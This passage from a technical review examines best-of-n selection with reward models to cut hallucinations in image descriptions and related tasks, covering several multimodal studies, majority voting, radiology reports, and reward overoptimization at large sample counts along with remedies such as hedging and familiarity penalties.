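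The hallucination rate can fall in at least two ways that make a description less useful. A vague phrase can replace a risky detail, as when "some objects" replaces a list of items on a table. Safe factual statements can also increase the word count without adding errors. Excluding analysis from the count prevents padding with comments about the mood, but not padding with obvious facts.

Padding alone is unlikely to explain the result for best-of-64. A description with the same number of false words would have to become 2.2 times as long for its hallucination rate to fall from 29% to 13%. Leaving out risky details is a more plausible concern. An 80-word description that is 29% false has about 23 false words, and removing 15 of them would lower the rate to about 13%. This would be a clear improvement if only false details disappeared, but if true ones disappeared too, the user would get a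 more accurate description with less information.

### Images from one source

The test images and the reward model's training images all came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Error rates can be very different for other kinds of images. Wang and colleagues found at least one error in 26% of the captions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for nature photographs, compared with 90% for film posters. The poster captions averaged 257 words and the nature captions 148, which probably explains part of the difference.

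*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect errors in captions. Most of the models that wrote the captions made more mistakes on illustrations and images with text than on buildings and scenery. A reward model trained on COCO photographs has had little training on illustrations or images with text. The 2023 experiment therefore supports best-of-n for ordinary photographs, but does not show whether the same classifier would work on charts, posters or screenshots.

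### Transfer to other generators

The reward model was trained only on InstructBLIP's descriptions, but the result for mPLUG-Owl is good evidence that it also works on text from other models. Best-of-16 raised mPLUG-Owl's accurate share from 47.6% to 70.7%, about the level of InstructBLIP's greedy output, without any new annotations. A developer may therefore be able to use one reward model with several generators.

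The evidence for LLaVA is much weaker. Its accurate share rose by only 2.9 points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero with 50 images. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that LLaVA's baseline was strong because its developers had trained it specifically to write detailed descriptions. A strong baseline leaves fewer errors for selection to remove, but LLaVA's relative reduction was also the smallest of the three. Its candidates may have varied less, or the classifier may have been worse at recognizing its errors. A worst-of-16 result for LLaVA would have helped test these explanations.

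*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describes the detector as generalizing well to both models. This is fair for mPLUG-Owl but too strong for LLaVA.

The reward scores transferred less well across generators than the rankings did. InstructBLIP's worst-of-64 descriptions had a much worse reward score than mPLUG-Owl's greedy ones (1.76 against 1.26), yet people found them more accurate (53% against 47.6%). A straight line fitted to the eight InstructBLIP rows overestimates the accuracy of all four rows from the other generators by 2 to 14 points. This mismatch does not matter when all candidates come from one generator, but it could cause mistakes if a program selected from a mixed pool or accepted every description scoring below a fixed threshold.

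Saito and colleagues found the opposite bias in general-purpose models, which tended to overrate their own captions. The 2023 reward model probably avoided this bias because it learned from human labels for InstructBLIP's errors.

The reductions measured in 2023 are a poor guide to what selection would achieve with current generators, because these make fewer errors and their errors are harder to detect. In Saito and colleagues' data, a 7-billion-parameter captioning model from 2023 made an error in 26.6% of its sentences, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. When Gemini 3 Pro scored one correct and one false sentence from the 2023 model, it gave the correct one the higher score about 85% of the time, but only 76% of the time for GPT-5's sentences.

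## Later tests on multimodal models

Later tests fill some of the gaps in the 2023 experiment, such as its missing coverage figures. The most informative tests also report results for a random pick and an oracle, so readers can calculate how much of the available improvement a scorer achieves.

### A generator that scores its own responses

DPO trains a generator on pairs of responses, and the trained generator can then serve as a reward model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used this for best-of-n. They built the training pairs without human labels:

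1. Sample several responses to the same image and prompt from the generator.
2. Split each response into single claims and turn each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clock reads about 11:20.
3. Put the questions to a labelling model and count the claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes".
4. Pair responses with different counts, and prefer the one with fewer rejected claims.

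Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made this way, compared with 66.7% when the labelling model rated whole responses. After four rounds of DPO, the trained generator scored new responses with

r(y) = (β/T) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of response y under the trained model, π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model used in DPO, T is the number of tokens and β is a constant. A response scores well if training made it more likely.

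Dividing by T corrects a bias towards short responses. If training lowered the log-probability of a typical token by 0.02, the undivided score would be −2β for a 100-token response and −4β for a 200-token one, even if both were equally accurate. In a best-of-64 test with LLaVA 1.5, responses picked using the undivided score were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples, while those picked using the divided score were 3.9 words longer.

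Yu and colleagues tested two generators. The 7-billion-parameter one was LLaVA 1.5, with labels from a larger model. The 12-billion-parameter one was OmniLMM, which labelled its own responses. Both columns headed "single" are for the generator after DPO:

| Measure | 7B, single | 7B, best-of-32 | 12B, single | 12B, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a false object | 10.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
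| Object HalBench, false object mentions | 5.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination | 32.3% | 28.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| MMHal-Bench, quality score (higher is better) | 2.95 | 3.07 | 3.15 | 3.44 |
| MHumanEval, responses with a hallucination | 44.5% | 39.7% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| RefoMB, wins against GPT-4V on trustworthiness | 47.2% | 55.7% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| RefoMB, wins against GPT-4V overall | 22.5% | 24.4% | 28.3% | 30.3% |

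Selection improved every figure except the 12B model's 4.5% on Object HalBench, which counts false common objects in detailed descriptions. DPO had already cut that rate from 19.4%, so selection had little left to remove. There was more to remove on MMHal-Bench, which uses short questions and counts any kind of hallucination, because almost a third of the 12B model's answers still contained one. The 7B result supports this explanation, because that model started from a higher rate on Object HalBench and selection cut it by a third. The last 4.5% may also consist of errors that recur in all 16 samples, or that the score fails to detect because it comes from the same training as the model. Two other benchmarks have no best-of-n results because their questions need only a one-token answer.

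The improvements on MMHal-Bench and MHumanEval are not independent evidence, because 96 of MHumanEval's 146 items come from MMHal-Bench. But people marked the errors on MHumanEval, while GPT-4 marked them on MMHal-Bench. Both benchmarks are also small. For the 12B model, hallucinated answers fell from 31 to 25 out of 96 on MMHal-Bench, and from 52 to 43 out of 146 on MHumanEval.

Picking responses by the 12B model's score also reduced false objects in responses from LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. This worked better than picking the response with the lowest perplexity, which is the one whose tokens are most probable on average. The result is further evidence that one scorer can work for several generators.

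### Best-of-30 with a coverage figure

In *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured object coverage as well as hallucination. They generated 30 captions per image with LLaVA-Next-7B, six at each of five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and had GPT-4o pick the best. CHAIRs fell from 32.4% with greedy decoding to 27.1%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 52% to 45%. Object coverage on the AMBER benchmark rose from 63.9% to 65.3%, so the improvement did not come from leaving objects out.

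However, GPT-4o is a general-purpose judge and may prefer fuller descriptions, so the coverage result may not carry over to a reward model trained only to detect false statements. The 5.3-point drop in CHAIRs is also only moderately certain. With 500 images per method, it would be just inside the margin of error if the two sets of captions were independent, but the margin is probably smaller because both methods described the same images.

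Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, replaced GPT-4o with a trained value model, which estimates how well a caption fits the image. The value model picks the best of 30 full captions, and a second stage rewrites weak parts and adds missing details. CHAIRs fell to 23.1%. The paper does not report scores for the first-stage captions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from selection.

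Deria and colleagues also list results for greedy decoding and best-of-30 with GPT-4o that exactly match the earlier paper's, although the two papers name different years of the COCO validation set. These rows are therefore probably not an independent replication. The reported times are also hard to compare. Best-of-30 took 668 seconds per caption and the two-stage method took 108, although the first stage of the two-stage method also generates 30 captions. Sampling cannot explain this gap, so the cause is more likely the judging or the implementation.

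### A linear head on a frozen model

The most complete comparison of selectors dates from October 2026. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues built a very small scorer on top of Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models whose weights they left frozen. The score of a response is

s(x, y) = w · (1/T) Σ hₜ,

where hₜ is the model's internal state at token t of the response, T is the number of tokens and w is a list of learned weights. The states come from 4 layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model and 12 below the top in the 8-billion one. For the smaller model, w has only 2,048 numbers, and these are all that training changes.

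The formula averages over the whole response, whereas the 2023 classifier gave a separate probability for each sentence. One false word in a 200-token caption directly affects only one of the 200 averaged states, though the states at later tokens may also reflect it.

Li and colleagues trained two kinds of head with the Bradley–Terry loss:

- The edit-trained head learned to score a human-written caption above a damaged copy of it. Most of the damage was a changed colour, number, size or spatial word, so "a red fence" might become "a blue fence". Other copies had shuffled sentences or an ending from another caption, and some of the rejected captions belonged to a different image. A program made these changes, so no one had to label anything.
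- The error-trained head learned from the generators' own responses. Automatic checks sorted these into correct and wrong, using CHAIR for captions and the known answer for questions. Each training pair contained one correct and one wrong response to the same prompt. There were 3,462 pairs, and about 70% of them came from questions.

Both heads need some labelled data. The researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer for the edit-trained head. The checks for the error-trained head rely on COCO's object labels and on answer keys.

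The edit-trained heads did well as judges. They correctly ranked 76.2% of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench with the 2B model, 76.5% with the 8B model and 81.0% with the 32B model. Over the whole benchmark, the 32B head scored 72.4%, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o.

### Sixteen captions per photograph

For best-of-16, Li and colleagues used two generators, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and two sets of 500 captioning prompts with COCO photographs. They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95. The table gives CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one false object:

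| Prompts and generator | Greedy | Edit-trained head (8B) | Error-trained head (2B) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B generator | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First set, 8B generator | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B generator | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second set, 8B generator | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The edit-trained head picked worse captions than greedy decoding produced in all four tests. Averaged over the tests, 39.7% of its picks contained a false object, compared with 39.1% of random picks from the same pools and 37.1% of greedy captions. The head was therefore about as good as random choice, and the loss against greedy decoding came mostly from sampling at temperature 1.

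In the oracle figures, more than 90% of the pools had at least one caption out of 16 that mentioned no false object, so better captions were available. If every caption had the same 61% chance of mentioning no false object, whatever the image, almost every pool would contain one. The failures must therefore be concentrated in images that are hard for the generators to caption.

However, the oracle's results may overstate how much selection can reduce hallucination. The oracle picks the caption that CHAIR rates best, which could be very short or contain a false object that CHAIR doesn't recognize. Li and colleagues did not measure the coverage of any selector's picks.

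### Planted errors

A scorer that ranked three quarters of difficult hallucination pairs correctly still did no better than chance on a pool of captions. To find out why, Li and colleagues added captions with planted errors to the pools, using a language model or a template to copy a real caption and introduce a mistake. Every scorer they tested scored the original above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time, but the CHAIRs of the captions picked from the pool didn't change.

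An original caption and its copy with a planted error share almost all their words, so even a small effect of the error on the score decides which one ranks higher. Sixteen real captions also differ in wording, length and choice of details, each of which can change the score. A planted error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a pool.

Suppose two captions differ in many ways, their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an error in one lowers its score by 0.3 to 1.1. The accurate caption would score higher only 58% to 78% of the time.

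This calculation would still predict some improvement from best-of-16, but the edit-trained head brought none. One likely reason is that real errors are harder to detect than planted ones. The generators and the scorer belong to the same model family, so a false object that seemed plausible to the generator may also seem plausible to the scorer. The head may also give higher scores to longer captions, which have more room for false objects. On part of a separate benchmark, scores from 8B heads of this kind had a correlation of 0.44 with response length.

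A further check used edits that kept a caption true. The 2B head scored the original higher than the edited version 51% of the time, close to the even split one would hope for when both are accurate. A scorer that used the probability of the text scored the original higher 91% of the time, so it was reacting to the edit itself, while the 2B head responded more specifically to false content. The 8B head was less neutral than the 2B head, scoring the original higher only 29% of the time.

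The choice of negative examples can also make a scorer harmful. Li and colleagues trained another head to prefer human-written captions to the generator's captions of the same images. The captions it picked contained a false object 42.3% of the time on average, which was worse than choosing at random. The head had learned to recognize human writing, which doesn't help it choose among captions that were all written by a model.

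### Learning from the generator's own errors

The error-trained head was better than greedy decoding in every captioning test, by 5.1 points on average (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). That is about 17% of the distance from greedy decoding to the oracle. It was 7.0 points better than a random pick, but about 2 of those points only made up for the loss from sampling.

The 5.1-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the head's training pairs came from the same pools of captions that the researchers used to test it. They also trained a version without captions from the second set of prompts. On that set, this version was 4.1 points better than greedy decoding (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9), while the full version was 6.3 points better. The 4.1-point gain is a better guide to performance on new images, and is about 13% of the distance to the oracle.

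A more serious limitation is that CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the test results. The head may have learned to find captions that CHAIR rates well, for example because they mention fewer objects from the COCO list. The results don't show whether false attributes and relations also became rarer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an independent measure is needed to check whether the captions remained as informative. They also ran each selector with only one random seed, so the intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs.

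The same approach worked for generated images, where a false object is one that doesn't match the prompt. Qwen-Image generated 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked them. A random pick passed 76.5% of the time, and an oracle's pick passed 95.6% of the time. Picks by an 8B head trained on errors had a pass rate 5.4 points higher than random picks (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3), while picks by a head trained on edited captions were 6.5 points below random.

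Li and colleagues also tested the best and worst responses as training examples. They trained the 2B generator with DPO on pairs that the 8B edit-trained head had picked as best and worst, and compared the result with training on random pairs:

| Training pairs | Captions with a false object | False object mentions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 words |
| random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 words |
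| best and worst by the edit-trained head | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 words |
| correct and wrong by automatic checks | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 words |

The best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest share of captions with a false object, but the captions were also 7% shorter. Per object mention, these pairs did only slightly better than random pairs. The researchers conclude that they have not shown any benefit from the choice of pairs. This agrees with the finding from text models that the worst response may be no more useful as a negative example than a random one.

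### When a majority vote is better

For questions with short answers, a majority vote can select the most common answer among the n samples without a reward model.

Suppose a model is asked 16 times how many chairs are in a photograph, and it answers "three" 12 times and "four" 4 times. A majority vote returns "three". If a reward model scores each "three" at 0.4 and each "four" at 0.9, best-of-16 returns "four". A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer, so "three" wins by 4.8 to 3.6. Best-of-16 is right only if the photograph shows four chairs.

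Li and colleagues compared these selectors on 500 hard questions about COCO photographs, which the language model Claude had written. Of these, 241 were about counting or spatial relations. The last selector before the oracle needs no training and picks the response that the frozen 2B model finds most probable:

| Questions and generator | Greedy | Majority vote | Edit-trained head (2B) | Edit-trained head (8B) | Weighted vote | Most probable | Oracle |
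|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2B generator | 68.4% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.4% | 94.0% |
| All, 8B generator | 64.8% | 66.8% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 74.2% | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| Counting and spatial, 2B generator | 53.5% | 60.6% | 63.1% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| Counting and spatial, 8B generator | 48.1% | 48.5% | 62.2% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 60.2% | 80.9% |

With the 8B generator, the scorers had a clear advantage over the vote. The generator's most common answer made up 85% of the samples on average, so a vote changed little. The 2B head beat the vote by 10.8 points across all questions. With the 2B generator, whose answers varied more, the differences between the vote and the trained heads were too small to be reliable.

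Training the head added little here. With the 8B generator, the untrained selector was within 2 points of the 2B head, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer could therefore get most of this benefit from an existing model. One language model both wrote and checked the questions, which is another reason for caution.

On the established benchmarks MathVista and MMMU, majority voting scored highest, by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The most common answer was usually correct, and a scorer that overrides a reliable majority introduces more errors than it fixes. On these benchmarks, the edit-trained heads were useful only for weighting votes. A developer can check which case applies by measuring how often the most common answer is correct on a sample of questions with known answers.

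The best selector on these hard questions closed 54% of the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle, compared with 17% for captions. A short answer contains one claim, so its score mostly reflects whether that claim fits the image, while a caption's score has to reflect all of its claims at once.

Choosing among sampled answers cannot help when none of them is correct. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to draw 16 answers to each question in four sets of medical questions with images. At least one answer was correct for 82% of the questions in one set, but only 62% to 65% in the other three. Their method starts from the majority answer and makes a limited number of checks on single claims, such as whether a finding is visible in part of the image. Each check raises the scores of answers that agree with its result and lowers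 the scores of answers that contradict it. This corrected some of the majority vote's errors, but did not always help.

### Chest X-ray reports

Two long texts are almost never identical, so a simple vote doesn't work for descriptions. Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, avoided this problem by grouping reports with the same medical findings. They drew 128 reports for each chest X-ray from the generator MAIRA-2 and scored every sentence with a small trained model. They then compared two ways to choose:

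- Plain best-of-128 returns the report with the highest average sentence score.
- The grouped version first uses a labelling program to sort the reports by the findings they list. It adds up the scores in each group and returns the best report from the group with the highest total.

The measure was F1-CheXbert, which compares the findings in the chosen report with those in the radiologist's report. It penalizes missed findings as well as invented ones, so it doesn't measure hallucination alone. The grouped version scored 0.357, and plain best-of-128 scored 0.308.

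Plain selection may even have been worse than no selection. Ordinary MAIRA-2 reports scored 0.329 in another test in the same paper, and the 7.4% improvement reported in the abstract for the grouped version implies a similar baseline of about 0.332.

A likely reason is that the scorer, a text model with half a billion parameters, receives the clinical context and the report but not the X-ray. It can learn which statements are usually true, such as that there is no collapsed lung, but it cannot check them against the image. Best-of-128 would then favour reports of normal findings and miss real abnormalities.

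The same scores were useful for filtering reports across patients. When Thomas and colleagues discarded the 10% of reports with the lowest average score, the F1-CheXbert of the rest rose from 0.329 to 0.344. A text model can detect that some patients' cases are harder to report on than others, but choosing among 128 reports on the same X-ray requires judging the image itself.

### Benchmark rank and value for selection

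The October 2026 results cast doubt on choosing a reward model by its benchmark score. The error-trained head selected captions best, but it correctly ranked only 69% of the hallucination pairs on VL-RewardBench, compared with 77% for the 2B edit-trained head. On the hard questions, the 2B edit-trained head selected better from the 8B generator's answers than the 8B edit-trained head did, even though the 8B head had the higher benchmark score.

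Reward heads with similar scores on one benchmark can perform differently on another. Li and colleagues sorted the edited captions by whether CLIP, the image-text matching model, could detect the edit, and trained two further heads, one on each extreme. The two heads were within a point of each other on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 6.4 points apart on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench. The head trained on the edits that CLIP could detect also chose better captions than the 8B edit-trained head, by 3.8 points of CHAIRs, but was 2.9 points worse on questions.

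These results seem to contradict the strong correlation *VL-RewardBench* found between judges' scores on its benchmark and their value for selecting answers. But its six judges were general-purpose models of very different ability, choosing among answers to academic questions. Li and colleagues compared small heads with similar scores, where the type of training pair matters more than overall ability. A benchmark may thus be good enough to rule out weak judges but not to choose between similar ones. *ViLBench* (2025), which tested seven vision-language models as scorers for best-of-n, also found that a better vision-language model is not necessarily a better reward model. Its results suggest that such scorers help less with complex visual perception than with formal reasoning.

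Part of the mismatch comes from differences in what is being compared. VL-RewardBench pairs responses from other models, with errors that annotators considered clear. Best-of-n compares many responses from one generator, whose errors are similar. About 70% of the error-trained head's training pairs came from questions, so it was trained on few examples of the other kinds of comparison in the benchmark.

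The overlap between VL-RewardBench and the RLAIF-V training set also distorts the ranking. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs they used came from this overlap. Models they had fully fine-tuned on RLAIF-V ranked about 80% of those pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on that data. The advantage disappeared on the other 921 pairs. Li and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on the task it will perform, by measuring how well it picks the best of several responses from one's own generator.

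## When the highest-scoring response is not the most accurate

A reward model that selects well from 16 responses may select badly from 1,000. As n grows, the selected response comes from a smaller group at the top of the score range. The reward model can score that group inaccurately even if it scores ordinary responses well. Accuracy may then stop improving or fall while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

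### How a larger pool can make the result worse

The normal model used earlier to estimate the gain from a larger n treats the reward model's errors as random noise, so it predicts that accuracy will improve by less than the scores suggest but never decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about this kind of noise. Accuracy can fall only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

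Suppose 1 in 200 of a generator's descriptions has a feature that the reward model greatly overrates. These descriptions are 40% false but outscore all the others. The rest behave as in the earlier example, with 20% false words on average, a standard deviation of 8 points and a correlation of 0.5 between score and accuracy:

| n | Chance that the pool contains an overrated description | Average share of false words in the winner |
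|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| 64 | 27% | 18.7% |
| 256 | 72% | 31.3% |

At first, extra samples mostly bring better descriptions. That benefit grows very slowly, while the chance of drawing an overrated description grows almost in proportion to n until that chance becomes large. Testing this reward model on a few ordinary responses would probably miss the problem, because only 1 in 200 has the feature.

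### Measuring the peak

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgments than people could provide. They let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges, and used its preferences to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected text responses with the small models and scored the winners with the gold model. The gold score followed the curve

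R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement over an ordinary sample and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is about log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the improvement peaks at α²/(4β). The improvement falls back to zero at d = α/β, and beyond that the selected responses are worse than ordinary ones.

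For example, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 147. With a worse reward model that has β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 1, or n ≈ 6:

| n | Improvement, β = 0.25 | Improvement, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 147 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

With the better reward model, best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the possible improvement, and sampling well past the peak does little harm. With the worse reward model, best-of-64 gives much worse results than best-of-4.

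In the experiments, larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Accuracy can peak at a small n. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested best-of-n on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, with a generator and a reward model of 8 billion parameters each. Within the range of 2 to 48 samples, accuracy declined while the reward score kept rising. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found reward hacking on some datasets but not others, so a value of n that is safe for one task may be too large for another.

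### How the peak depends on training data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and selection may move the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

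√min(log M, K).

Stronger selection helps when K is smaller than log M. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data limits the improvement, and stronger selection brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1 for large n, so the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to M. The improvement grows very slowly with M. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

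The theory makes the strong simplifying assumption that the quality of each response is independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about any others. In practice, a reward model that learns to spot a wrong jacket colour in one photograph can apply what it learned to another.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak improvement and log M explained 99.0%, too close for this result alone to distinguish them. The evidence for √log M was clearer with the larger reward models. All the fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so a developer should expect diminishing returns from more comparisons of the same kind.

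### Hedging against high scores

One remedy is to rely less on the highest score, as Soft Best-of-n does. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) place this method on a scale from worst-of-n, through a random pick, to best-of-n. They find that moving back from the best-of-n end helps most when the reward model is poor.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares overoptimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If scores are uniformly distributed, its outputs come very close to the best possible trade-off between expected score and KL divergence, and the developer only has to set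 μ.

Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the right strength of selection for any of these methods. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect responses that have both a reward-model score and a trusted quality score, for example from a much larger model.
2. Replace each reward-model score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1.
3. Use the trusted scores to estimate q(u), the true quality of responses at percentile u.
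4. Solve ∫ q(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0 for n, and round the answer.

The equation sets the slope of best-of-n's average quality to zero. Its middle factor is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/n), which is the 94th percentile for n = 16. Increasing n slightly from 16 therefore shifts weight from responses below the 94th percentile to those above it. At the best n, this shift does not change average quality.

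Average true quality can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the true quality of the responses. Suppose quality is 1 for responses with scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.63 at n = 3, 0.27 at n = 30, 0.69 at n = 300 and 0.37 at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it. A careful user of HedgeTune would plot the whole curve of average quality against n rather than accept the first solution.

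In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the reward model's ranking among the top 5%. From about n = 50, Soft Best-of-n at its best setting produced responses with about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. Hedging kept quality at its peak in cases where overoptimization occurred, but when the reward model was always misleading, not selecting at all worked best.

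Collecting the trusted scores takes the most work, although the method needs them only once. For image descriptions, people would have to mark errors in many descriptions of each photograph, and M-HalDetect has only four per photograph.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a related method, Best-of-Tails, which uses the shape of the distribution of high scores to set how cautious the selection is.

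### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A reward model is more likely to make mistakes on responses unlike those it has seen. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score:

1. Take the internal state of the frozen reward model at one of its layers as a target.
2. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce this target on typical responses from the generator.
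3. For each new candidate, measure the predictor's squared error. A large error suggests an unusual response.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of score − λ × error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one candidate has a score of 2.0 and an error of 1.5, and another has a score of 1.6 and an error of 0.2. With λ = 0.8, the adjusted scores are 0.80 and 1.44, so the second candidate ranks higher.

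Yu, Wu and Block tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and a set of varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best n | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, n = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
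| MATH-500, best n | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MATH-500, n = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BBH-Hard, best n | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| BBH-Hard, n = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The predictor succeeded on those tests even though it was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

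The penalty probably would not work as well on hallucination. Hallucinated objects are often familiar, like the fork that a captioning system added to its description of a plate of broccoli. An accurate mention of something unusual could therefore receive a larger penalty than a plausible falsehood.

### Is best-of-n suboptimal?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n makes good use of an imperfect reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show that in some cases the average true quality of the response best-of-n selects is lower than that of a good alternative by at least about 0.17 × √n × e, where e is the reward model's root-mean-square error. Quadrupling n doubles this minimum loss. They propose a more complicated selection rule that limits how far the distribution of selected responses can move from the generator's own.

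Sriraman and Block defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the selected response is truly better than an ordinary one, with ties counting as half. The reward model's error, ε, is how often its ranking of two ordinary responses differs from their true ranking. They prove that best-of-n's shortfall is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. One is n·ε·log(1/ε), which grows with n because of reward hacking. The other, which shrinks as n grows, measures how much of the ideal output distribution n samples cannot reproduce. When n is chosen optimally, no other method that samples and scores responses can guarantee a substantially better win rate.

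The two results are compatible because the win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is. Suppose the selected description has 2 percentage points fewer false words than an ordinary one in 95% of cases, and 60 points more in the other 5%. Its win rate is 95%, but its average hallucination rate is 1.1 points higher than the ordinary description's.

For hallucination, the criticism therefore applies when the measure is the average share of false words. If the measure is instead whether a description contains any error, as with CHAIRs, each response is either right or wrong. According to both papers, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then optimal, meaning that no other rule can guarantee much better results with an equally inaccurate reward model. Even so, selection may not beat greedy decoding.

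Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that avoids reward hacking as N grows. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M. With N = 64 and M = 16, it picks one of the top four. In the invented example above, it would return an overrated description 8% of the time, compared with 27% for best-of-64. M alone controls how strong the selection is, so drawing more samples doesn't make it stronger. The developer still has to choose M well, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice. They give proofs but no experiments.

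### What is untested on image descriptions

The overoptimization curves and tested remedies above all come from experiments on text tasks, which did not measure hallucination in image descriptions. The 2023 experiment showed no decline up to n = 64, but it was too small to rule one out.

The nearest multimodal test, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), studies robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. As n grew, best-of-n increasingly selected actions whose predicted scores were too high. Soft Best-of-n with 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and completing the task under every type of scoring error.

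A developer can look for the sample count at which accuracy peaks by generating one large pool of responses per image, selecting the highest-scoring response from random subsets of different sizes, and having people check the selected responses for errors. The developer should stop increasing the sample count once accuracy levels off, even if the reward score is still improving.

### Fewer errors because the description contains less

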